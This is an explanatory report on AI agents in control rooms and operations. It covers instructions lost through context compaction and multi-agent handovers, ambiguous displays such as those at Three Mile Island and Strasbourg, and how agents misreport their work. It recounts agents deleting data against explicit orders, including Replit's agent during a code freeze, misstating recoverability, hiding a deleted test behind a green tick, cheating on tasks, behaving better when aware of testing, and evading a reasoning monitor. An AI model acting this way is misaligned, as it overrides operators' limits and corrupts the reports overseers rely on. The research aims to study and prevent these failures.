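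After the deletions, OpenClaw apologised to Yue and wrote her instruction into its memory file as a hard rule. Such files survive compaction, as Tom's Hardware notes, but they help the agent only if the harness reloads them afterwards. In Chen's tests, rules that entered the history as memory entries were nearly as vulnerable as rules typed by the user, while rules in the protected system message lost nothing.

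An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still made deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time. If a deletion would do real damage, the delete function itself should require the operator's approval.

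### Conditions that stay in the text but lose their force

Agents also hand work to one another. One may review a request, a second plan the work and a third carry it out, and the third often sees only a written handover. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens on the way to a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. They describe a blocker with four fields, shown here for an agent that has to send a document about a vendor outside the company before a deadline:

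| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action has to wait | Do not send the document yet |
| Prerequisite | What must happen first | Approval from security review |
| Responsible authority | Who can resolve it | The security review team |
| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Request the approval |

In this example, the reviewing agent correctly reported that the approval was missing. The handover still mentioned the approval, but called it "a formality that will be completed after". The executing agent acknowledged that there was no approval and asked to send the document anyway.

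A handover note preserves a condition only if it still says that the action must wait until the condition is met. This one kept the word "approval" but left out the requirement to wait for it, so a check for missing words would not have caught the omission.

Sun and colleagues therefore measured the handover text and the resulting action separately. They ran 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, using invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs. In every episode, a reviewer with the full record first identified the blocker correctly. A model then wrote a handover in a prescribed way, and an executor chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. Permissions never changed, so any weakening of the blocker came from the handover.

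| How the handover treated the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
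| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Summarising over several steps damaged the most handovers, but deferring ownership led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a vague summary gives an agent little information to act on, whereas a note that someone will handle the approval later gives it a reason to proceed.

How often the executor took forbidden actions also depended on its instructions, which were to treat the handover as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The next test confirmed that a more suspicious executor does less harm with the same text.

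For that test, Sun and colleagues took 64 handovers, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. Given the unchanged handovers, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action. The repair also updated the handover's status labels and recommended action, so the improvement did not come from the four added sentences alone.

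The stop status mattered most. Restoring every field except the stop status left the rate of forbidden actions at 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other fields still gave 0%. In a related comparison with newly written handovers, adding only the prerequisite left the rate at 73.4%, so an agent can evidently read that approval is missing without concluding that it must wait.

Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the handovers themselves were left unchanged and 95.3% of them remained damaged. The check protects only one decision by one agent, so the next agent to read the same text, or the operator who takes over at the end of the shift, gets the damaged version without the check. A team that looked only at final actions would see almost no problem.

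The size of these effects may differ in a working control room, because the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short menu of actions, and the several steps of summarising were simulated within a single response. A small trial with separate agents in two common frameworks found the same pattern, though. Scoring relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the handover and partly on automatic text matching. Five AI judges assessed 240 handovers without seeing those scores. They agreed with the scores in 93% of cases overall but in only 65% on who was responsible, so the figures for that field are weak.

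All the receivers were AI models too. A person who saw the word "formality" might call to check, or might be just as trusting at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

### How small losses add up

Losses that look tolerable at one step can become serious over a long chain. If each step keeps a fraction *r* of the conditions and the losses are independent, *n* steps keep *r*ⁿ. If each step keeps 95%, ten steps keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To keep 95% after ten steps, each step would have to keep about 99.5%.

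In practice, losses are unlikely to be independent. Some rules are easier to lose than others, so early summaries may drop those and keep the rules that are more likely to last. Results from the programming tasks in Salle and colleagues' study fit this pattern. The first summary kept about 69% of the three rules. If each later summary had kept the same share of the remaining rules, under 3% would have survived the tenth, but about 36% did. The comparison is rough because different models compacted at different rates and fewer runs reached the later summaries.

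The loss can also be worse when errors in successive handovers are related. The same model, given the same prompt, may make the same omission every time. Once one handover has called a required approval a formality, the next writer has no reason to describe it as required. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

An agent that can reread the original instruction may recover a condition that an earlier summary left out. This is the best argument for sending each agent the original blocker along with the latest summary. If ten agents each receive a copy from the source with 95% reliability, the tenth has a 95% chance of getting it, compared with about 60% if it passes through ten successive handovers that are each 95% reliable.

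### Whether to pass on the whole history

Passing on everything can make the next agent's work worse. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks, between a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one from the same company. The new model kept the changes already made to the code and received the full history, a summary or no history.

When a stronger model took over from a weaker one with the full history, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between them for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. Without the history, it recovered 64% and 84%. For the Claude pair, starting again from scratch with the stronger model was cheaper and more successful than continuing from the full history. The stronger model may have been following the weaker one's mistaken approach.

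The result reversed when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. With the full history, the weaker Claude model kept 50% of the quality advantage and the weaker GPT model kept 79%. Without the history, the Claude model kept 28% and the GPT model kept 53%.

These results cover quality and cost in coding tasks, and the study did not measure whether prohibitions survived the handover. Still, they suggest treating reasoning and rules differently. An agent that escalates a stubborn fault to a stronger model might do well to leave out its failed theories, but it should still pass on any rule against restarting the server.

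### Assistants that relay messages between people

The same losses can occur when AI assistants relay messages between two people. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives an invented example in four exchanges. A head of state asks an assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading and does not mention the choice. The ministry's assistant then takes the letter as an order, because orders and queries look much alike in official correspondence. The minister reads a summary with no hedging in it and takes the plain wording as a sign of urgency.

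Each of these mistakes is ordinary. Abbaschian's taxonomy draws on nine fields of research and lists eleven ways misunderstandings happen. Eight mainly create a difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood, two mainly enlarge an existing difference, and one determines whether anybody notices and repairs it. In the example, several of the first eight occur and nobody repairs the misunderstanding.

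In conversation, people stop to fix a problem in hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites, and they do so less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. In the relayed exchange, the minister cannot hear the head of state hesitate, and the head of state never sees what the minister read. Only an assistant receives the evidence of understanding that speakers depend on, as Clark and Brennan describe.

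Abbaschian's analysis covers single exchanges and leaves how errors grow along a chain to later work, so it explains how such a failure could happen but not how often it does. The remedies follow from the theory but have not been tested directly. Suppose a plant supervisor asks her assistant, "Can we take pump 2 offline tonight?", and the technician's assistant tells him that she wants pump 2 offline tonight. If the message included her original sentence, the technician could see that it was a question. Any read-back should also go to the supervisor, because two assistants can confirm a message to each other and both have it wrong.

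## Displays and terms that stand for more than one thing

A message can mislead even if it passes through every summary and handover unchanged, because the display or word used to convey it fits more than one situation. The on-call engineer's green tick, for example, appeared when the job finished, whether or not the backups were still there.

### What makes an interface ambiguous

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) gives an exact definition, but for agents that use tools (programs an agent can call), not for people who read screens. For example, an agent might ask a payment service to pay a supplier and lose the connection before the reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. Trying again could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid.

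To put this generally, let *h* and *h′* be two histories, meaning two possible courses of events up to now. Let Γ(*h*) be what the interface shows after *h*, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of next actions that are safe after *h* and fit the task's rules. The interface is ambiguous when

Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅

The two histories look the same, and no single action is safe after both. Histories that look alike do no harm if one action is safe after both. For example, if the payment service let the agent look up the payment, doing so would be safe after either history, and on a strict reading the ambiguity would be gone.

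A more capable model can better guess whether a payment went through before a timeout, but it cannot guarantee the right action. If the payment went through in 30% of these cases, an agent that always retried would pay twice in 30% of them, and one that never retried would leave the bill unpaid in the other 70%.

An interface can deal with this ambiguity by showing which event happened, as a payment look-up does, or by making the same action safe in either case. For example, if the service recognises a repeated request by its number and ignores it, the agent can try again without knowing what happened the first time.

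Wang tested such changes on the models Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison used matched pairs of runs that had the same task, starting state, model and injected fault, and differed only in the interface.

| Injected fault | What the better interface added | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Connection interrupted during a task | A way to resume the same request | Recovery up 100 |
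| Running software lost its record of the task | A saved copy of that record | Recovery up 100 |
| Reply lost after the action took effect | Recognition of repeated requests | Duplicate actions down 56.9 |
| Data or permissions changed before the action | A check that both were still current | Unsafe actions down 50.0 |
| Wrong report of success or failure | A check of the actual result | False final claims down 27.8 |

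Another change showed agents only the tools relevant to the task. This saved about 4,000 tokens of context without making the right tool harder to find.

The two 100-point results nearly follow from the set-up, since an agent with no way to resume a request cannot resume it. The other three are more informative because a careful model could have made up for the poor interface, and one partly did. Checking the actual result reduced false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen but made no difference for GPT, which already reported cautiously. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 37.5 to 76.4 points for duplicate actions. Because Wang injected the faults, the figures don't measure how often such faults occur in real work.

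### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

Applying the definition to a human reader goes beyond Wang's evidence. An operator sees many displays at once, can often go and look at the equipment, and may miss a plainly visible difference. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* that people can infer missing context and so tolerate ambiguity that makes agents fail. However, two well-documented accidents suggest that ambiguity can make trained people fail too.

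On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, but if it had stuck open, the operators needed to shut a second valve, the block valve, and keep the emergency cooling water running. They relied on the light, and the reactor lost coolant for over two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

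The President's Commission also found that the plant had installed that light because of an earlier incident in which the relief valve stuck open. The people who added it evidently knew that operators needed to see the valve's position, but they still connected the light to the command sent to the valve.

The light was ambiguous, but other instruments indicated that the valve was open. The operators did not heed them, though some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators also worried that the system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the flow alone.

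Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, sponsored work on one way to do this, using sensors that detect the noise of steam flowing through a valve, regardless of the signal sent to the valve. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six types of valve, in which noise levels were 100 to 1,000 times higher when the valve was open.

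The plant's emergency procedure did not explain that coolant would keep escaping past a stuck valve until someone closed the block valve. If the procedure had told operators to close the block valve whenever pressure kept falling, they probably would not have needed to know whether the light was right. Similarly, because the payment service ignores repeated requests, a sender can safely retry without knowing whether the first request went through.

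### Air Inter 148: an angle or a rate

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying as Air Inter Flight 148 approached Strasbourg through cloud. Its pilots could set the autopilot's descent either by angle, in degrees, or by rate, in feet per minute. They used the same control for both and read the setting in the same small window. The window left out the last two zeros of the rate, so an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*.

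The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for about 800. It struck a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 people.

Nobody has proved that a mode error caused the steep descent, though the matching digits make it an attractive explanation. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), part of the English version of the official French report, gives no certain cause. It calls it "quite probable" that the pilots either had the wrong mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel malfunctioned.

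If the mode was wrong, "33" stood for both an autopilot about to fly a normal slope, which the pilots could leave alone, and one about to dive, which they had to correct at once. The two displays differed slightly, because one had a decimal point and a label near the number named the active mode. A program reading the panel could easily have told them apart, so the panel does not meet Wang's definition. For a human reader, the first condition has to be looser, requiring only that the two histories produce displays that the reader does not reliably tell apart at a glance while busy with something else.

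A late change of approach suddenly gave the pilots a lot to do, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway. They spoke little and skipped many of the required call-outs, and the plane had no system to warn them of approaching ground. The Commission points out that every explanation it considered also requires the crew to have missed an obviously steep descent, so a clearer display window would have removed one of several causes.

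Airbus displays now show the full figure, "-3300". The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022) had called for unambiguous values in the units pilots normally use, with the same target shown on each pilot's main flight display.

This accident shows a limit to the common design advice to make modes visible, because the mode was already visible. The later design changed the look of the number the pilots were reading. A similar change would help with an agent that can either suggest deletions or carry them out. A small "suggest" or "act" label in the corner of the screen is easy to miss. A button that reads "Delete 40 files" in one mode and "List 40 files to delete" in the other shows the difference where the operator is already looking.

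### What "done" can mean

Agents repeat the problem with the Three Mile Island light when they report a command as if it were a result. In an invented example, Dana, the night analyst, tells her agent to cut a stolen laptop off the company network. The agent replies, "Done." This may mean that the agent sent the command, that the device-management system accepted it, or that a check has confirmed that the laptop can no longer connect.

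In this case the laptop is asleep in the thief's bag, so the system has put the command in a queue. Dana takes "done" to mean verified and moves on to the next alert. Had she known that the system had only accepted the command, she would have disabled the employee's account as well. (A standing rule to disable the account every time would protect her under any of the meanings, at the price of locking out an employee who may need to work.)

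Separate labels would help, such as "Sent 02:10. Accepted 02:10. Not yet verified." Each label needs its own source, for example the agent's log for the first, the management system's reply for the second and the network equipment for the third. If the agent fills in all three from its own log, Dana still can't tell whether the command worked, just as she couldn't from a light wired to the command. The verified state also needs a time, because a laptop that was off the network at 02:15 may be back on it by 07:00.

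Wang's results support checking the outcome. In an extra test, an action with several parts succeeded only partly, but the reply overstated how much had worked. Checking the result raised the accuracy of the agents' final claims by 51.9 points across 27 pairs of runs. The study did not test whether tired analysts read three labels correctly.

A similar problem arises when an agent's conclusions appear beside instrument readings. "Tank 4 pressure normal" may come from a gauge, or from an agent that inferred it from an hour-old log. If both use the same type and colour, the operator can't tell a measurement from an inference. It seems sensible to give AI output its own style and to show its source and time, but the argument for this is an analogy with the Three Mile Island light, not a trial with operators. A faint mark on every AI-written line could also go unnoticed, as the mode label did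 at Strasbourg.

### Labels that change their meaning

The displays described so far were ambiguous from the start. A label can also start out clear and later change meaning, which is harder to notice because the operator has already learned the original meaning.

First, the same agent can behave differently from run to run. Bansal and colleagues give two reasons. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. Removing that randomness does not fully solve the problem, because an agent's actions change its surroundings, which can lead to a different sequence of steps next time. For example, an agent that draws charts might fetch real data on one run and make the data up on the next.

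Suppose a monitoring agent writes "backup checked" every night. On Monday it restored a test file, and on Tuesday it only confirmed that the backup file existed. An operator who looked into Monday's report will assume that Tuesday's also means a test file was restored. The harness can prevent this by writing the status based on which check ran and leaving the agent to write the explanation.

An agent can seem inconsistent when it is not. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent that buys the more expensive of two parts because the cheaper one will not fit. A user who does not know this sees an agent that seems to have ignored the price. The user needs to be told the missing fact, and forcing the agent to behave uniformly would make the problem worse. Bansal and colleagues argue from examples like this and do not measure how often real or apparent inconsistency confuses people.

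Agents or organisations may also use the same label in different senses, which is called semantic divergence. For example, a hospital's agent might mark a fault "resolved" when the equipment works again for patients, while the manufacturer's agent marks it "resolved" when a temporary workaround is in place. Each agent follows its own rules consistently, but a nurse who reads the combined list may put a ventilator back into use when it still needs a repair.

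The obvious remedy is a shared vocabulary with written definitions, but someone needs the authority to impose it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments where one organisation governs all the agents, where several organisations share agreed rules, and where there is no central authority. In the first case, a manager can decide what "resolved" means. In the second, the hospital and the manufacturer have to negotiate the definition. In the third, which includes the open internet, an operator would do better to treat an unfamiliar agent's "resolved" as an unverified claim.

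Agents that use the same technical format don't necessarily mean the same thing either. Many agents now connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Wang points out that the protocol does not generally determine what evidence is enough to show that a requested result holds. Two agents can therefore exchange a valid "status: complete" message and mean different things by it. The shared format may even make people less likely to check what the message means.

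### Screens that rearrange themselves

Operators also identify equipment by its position on a screen. If pump 1 has been in the top left corner for three years, an operator will look there for pump 1 without reading the caption. An adaptive interface, which changes its content or layout to suit the situation, might move pump 3 into that corner because pump 3 has a fault. The operator could then act on the wrong pump.

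The argument for adaptive screens is that control rooms show far more information than anyone can take in, and software could make what matters at the moment more prominent. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis written with the control-systems company ABB, reviews the evidence for oil and gas operations. Some of the studies it cites found that adaptive interfaces reduced mental effort and improved the user's experience. Others found that menus that appear only briefly can take more effort to use than fixed ones, and that screens that change as people work can become less predictable and reduce situation awareness. Much of the research concerns other kinds of software, and Öberg notes that the effect on process-industry screens has not been examined.

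She recommends limited, predictable changes in a stable layout, with the operator in control. For example, the system could highlight pump 3 without moving it. The system could also propose larger changes that seem useful and wait for approval, an intermediate level of automation that her review also describes.

This advice is reasonable but has had little testing. The thesis's abstract refers to interviews with eight operators, but the list of participants contains one operator and one operator leader, both from pulp and paper. The others were mostly designers, managers and project leads. Six designers then tried three of the six principles by sketching a screen in ten minutes. Nobody used the resulting designs to run a real or simulated plant. Until someone does, a fixed layout is safer for any display that operators use in an emergency, if only because they already know where to look.

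### When uniform displays hide real differences

Shared vocabularies and stable layouts can make things too similar. The Commission of Investigation observed that new aircraft all displayed information in much the same way, partly for standardisation. It thought one result was barely distinguishable symbols for functions that behaved in complex ways. It still wanted an international standard, but one with better symbols. Menus can have the same weakness. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe menu options without clear distinctions as central to the false missile alert in Hawaii.

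Kahn and colleagues also compare the flight controls of the two main makers of large airliners. Airbus uses hard limits, which prevent the pilot from pushing the plane beyond what its designers consider safe. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. They conclude that neither approach is inherently better and that both work when the maker applies them consistently and explains any exceptions. They base this on both fleets' good safety records and a handful of accidents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the interface.

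Their main example of an unexplained change to a familiar design is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software that could adjust the plane's flight to keep it stable, and did not explain the change well to pilots. The cockpit was familiar, but the plane no longer behaved as pilots expected from experience. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots responded to the software in ways that Boeing had not assumed when it assessed the danger.

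AI agents can differ in the same way. One may refuse any command that would take a pump past its pressure limit, while another warns the operator and then obeys. If both have an identical button marked "Override", an operator who learned on the first may press it on the second, wrongly expecting it to refuse a command that would exceed the limit. Pilots have some protection from this because they usually stick to one type of aircraft, since retraining is costly, but an operator may supervise both agents in the same hour. Both agents can safely use the words "sent", "accepted" and "verified" if each word means the same thing on both, but the second agent's button should read "Exceed pressure limit".

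## What agents tell operators about their work

An agent can report that something is "verified" when it never checked it, even if the agent and its operator agree on what the word means. Operators rely on what agents tell them because an agent may run hundreds of commands in a night, and nobody on shift has time to read them all.

### From the log to the operator's belief

A report begins with a log of the agent's actions, which the harness usually writes automatically. The agent selects some of the entries, condenses them and puts them into words. The operator reads the report and forms a belief about the system.

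Suppose the on-call engineer's agent finishes clearing space on the server and writes, "Freed 40 GB. Backups are intact, nothing else used the deleted files, and the disk is at 61%." In this invented case, something goes missing at every step:

| Step | What happened | What the engineer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Deleting a cache slowed customer searches, but the log recorded only the command | There was a side effect |
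| Selecting | One deletion failed halfway, and the agent left it out because most of them worked | A folder is half deleted |
| Summarising | "Backup folder exists" became "backups are intact" | Nobody opened a backup |
| Wording | "Probably unused" became "nothing else used" | The agent was guessing |
| Reading | The disk was 61% full at 02:15, but she read the report at 03:30 | It is now 88% full |

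Better writing could fix the middle three rows but not the first, because the log doesn't record the slow searches. The report also lacks provenance, the record of where information came from and whether anyone checked it. If each statement had included its source and time, she could have seen that "intact" was based on a folder listing.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives a real example of loss at the selecting step. An agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and noted the deletion in its reasoning. Moments later, it gave its user a summary that left out the deletion and showed a green tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

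### What Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By 18 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lied about a test, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Then it deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

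The agent told Lemkin in a long confession that it had run commands without authorisation and had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, but its claim about "months of work" is doubtful. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, though the contacts may have taken longer to collect.

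The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while Fast Company credits Replit.

The agent could have found reason to doubt its answer. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. But the same passage described the rollback as affecting the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data, so the guide did not fully settle whether a rollback would work. The agent could accurately have reported that the guide suggested a rollback might work and that nobody had tried it.

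Here the agent made the damage sound worse than it was, although people usually worry that agents will make their work sound better. Its frank apology may have made the false claim that the data was gone easier to believe. An operator who accepts such a claim may start rebuilding, and could overwrite data that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement and found out that it was wrong.

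The false statement was also repeated after Lemkin corrected it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a post that Masad wrote on 20 July, a day after the correction, yet it still describes Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes". The article presents the agent's claim as fact and gives no source. The same can happen in an incident log, where a colleague may copy "unrecoverable" from one entry to the next without knowing that it was an agent's guess.

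The agent also told Lemkin that it had acted because it panicked when its database queries returned nothing. A log could confirm that the queries came back empty and that the deletion followed, but not that panic caused the deletion. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it did, but a number produced that way doesn't measure anything. Outsiders also can't compare the agent's account with a complete log, because most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

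Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes make a deletion less likely or easier to reverse, but none would stop an agent from misinforming its user about whether a rollback works.

### How often agents misreport their work

Lemkin's agent was an early one. Newer models do better on at least some tests, but they still misreport their work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) takes the term "upward deception" from research on organisations, where it describes subordinates hiding bad news from their managers. The paper found that when circumstances stop agents from finishing a task, they may similarly hide the failure or even claim steps they never carried out.

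Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. At that rate, if the cases were independent, an operator who read 50 reports would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The figure leaves out milder exaggeration. It also comes from programming, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works, a quick check that a night-shift operator may not have.

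Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Digital Applied, 2026). The card also covers 886 sessions of Anthropic's own day-to-day use. In those sessions, Mythos 5 repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts (*Mythos 5 Failure Log*, 2026), so a model that rarely writes dishonest summaries in a test can still be careless about verifying its claims.

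Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that it communicates more clearly than its predecessors, though a clear report can still be false. Days later, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described running the model on tasks that tempt models to cheat. ("Situational awareness" here means a model's awareness of being tested.) Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

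At first peralice thought that even the 10% was too high, because the model described its solutions so convincingly that the automatic graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the solution did. An operator responding to an alarm would be easier to fool than peralice, who was looking for cheating and still briefly believed the descriptions over the graders.

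The same tests give a reason to be careful with low rates. In one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls tentative, took a couple of days, used an artificial task and measured cheating rather than reporting. Still, if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, developers' figures may be lower than the rates operators will see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its own results: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

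### Reports that are out of date when read

Even an honest, careful agent can mislead an operator if the situation changes before she reads its report. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines this problem for a nuclear power plant where several agents share a chat room with the human operators. The agents watch alarms, look up procedures and prepare briefings, but cannot operate the plant.

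Each agent works from a snapshot of the plant and the conversation, taken when the software calls it. It does not see anything that happens while it is writing, unless the software interrupts it. Its answer may therefore follow from the snapshot but be unsafe by the time it appears.

A report can also make old information look new. Hildebrandt contrasts a plant signal read at 10:14:03 with a trend interpretation produced at 10:16:20. If the message shows only the second time, the reading looks more than two minutes newer than it is. If the operator opens the message at 10:25, she is relying on a reading about eleven minutes old. The harness can calculate that age when she opens the message and warn her if it exceeds a limit set for that signal.

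Hildebrandt proposes that every result include its source, its time, the query that produced it and what the query covered. An agent should not state that a valve is closed without saying how it knows and since when. It should also separate observations, interpretations and recommendations. An agent that has just queried the alarm system can reliably report which alarms are active but not what caused them, although it may write about both in the same confident tone.

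An agent's silence is also ambiguous. If the procedure agent does not respond to an alarm, it may have nothing to add, it may have timed out, or it may never have received the message. Hildebrandt suggests having agents send a short "pass" message with a reason, such as "outside my role" or "not enough evidence". The screen should also show when each agent last received information. Otherwise, people may mistake a stalled agent's silence for agreement.

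An operator who returns after an hour away needs a way to catch up. A full transcript is a poor way to do this, because she would have to reconstruct the situation from it while the plant keeps running. She should be able to ask what has changed since she left, where the agents disagree and which assumptions are out of date, and to pause the agents while she reads. These design proposals come from research on conversation and teamwork, and Hildebrandt reports no trial of them. The paper does describe a good test, which is whether trained operators who enter a busy room after an absence can correctly identify the state of the plant and what still needs a decision.

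### A model of what to show

Human-factors researchers were asking what an agent should show its operator before language models could write reports. Agent transparency is how far an interface shows what an agent perceives, why it acts and what it expects to happen. The best-known account of it is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Barnes and colleagues set out in three levels:

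1. The agent's plan and what it perceives.
2. Its reasoning.
3. The outcomes it predicts, and how likely it thinks they are.

The levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. One research team applied them to a robot that accompanies an infantry squad. At the first level, the display showed the robot's current resources; at the second, its priorities as it followed the squad; and at the third, the effect on its future resources. It also showed the uncertainty in all of these.

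Barnes and colleagues cite three military experiments in which such displays helped people accept an agent's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. In one of them, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions with only first-level information, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with both its reasoning and its predictions added.

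In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so a participant who always took its first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. Their workload and response times did not increase.

The result is encouraging, but people have a much stronger reason to read an agent's explanations when it is wrong in three cases out of eight than when it is wrong in one case out of fifty. The more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it needs help, a problem researchers call the automation conundrum.

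van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, looked at whether results like these hold up more widely. They screened 1,575 papers on safety-critical work and kept 17 experiments. Nine were military, and only one concerned nuclear power. Overall, transparency tended to help. Situation awareness and performance improved without extra mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents and could step in.

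The review's favourable conclusion does not extend to people who only monitor an agent, although some of the experiments covered that role. This matters for control rooms, where operators spend long stretches watching an agent that requests no input from them. Two earlier, smaller reviews were more cautious. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance. The other found that researchers had interpreted the levels of the SAT model differently, which could explain some of the conflicting results.

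### Whether operators need to see more

Barnes and colleagues point out that the SAT experiments tested static decisions. Each trial was "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the one before. Participants never had to work out whether an explanation from ten minutes ago still applied, which Hildebrandt's operators would have to do. The review's search also ended in January 2021, before today's agents existed. An agent that has run 300 commands could need pages to explain them, far more than it would need to explain why it recommends one of two plans.

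If an agent sends 40 reports in a shift and each full explanation takes three minutes to read, an operator needs two hours to read them all. Reading a fifteen-second summary of each would take ten minutes. The experiments do not show that people can absorb unlimited detail without any downside, and operators often skip what an interface shows them.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. Someone who builds a display for an experiment can make sure it shows the reasons the agent actually used. A language model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without being true. Lemkin's agent gave him a reason when it told him it had panicked, and a prediction when it said a rollback would fail. This was the information recommended at the model's second and third levels, but the prediction was wrong.

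Hiding a model's reasoning from operators would be a mistake. The agent in Zhang's example admitted in its reasoning that it had deleted a test, so anyone who read that part would have known. According to Digital Applied's summary of one Anthropic test, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught every sabotage attempt, but 9.2% of attempts went undetected when the model stopped writing its reasoning out. Reasoning is much more useful for showing that an agent's report is wrong than for confirming that it is right.

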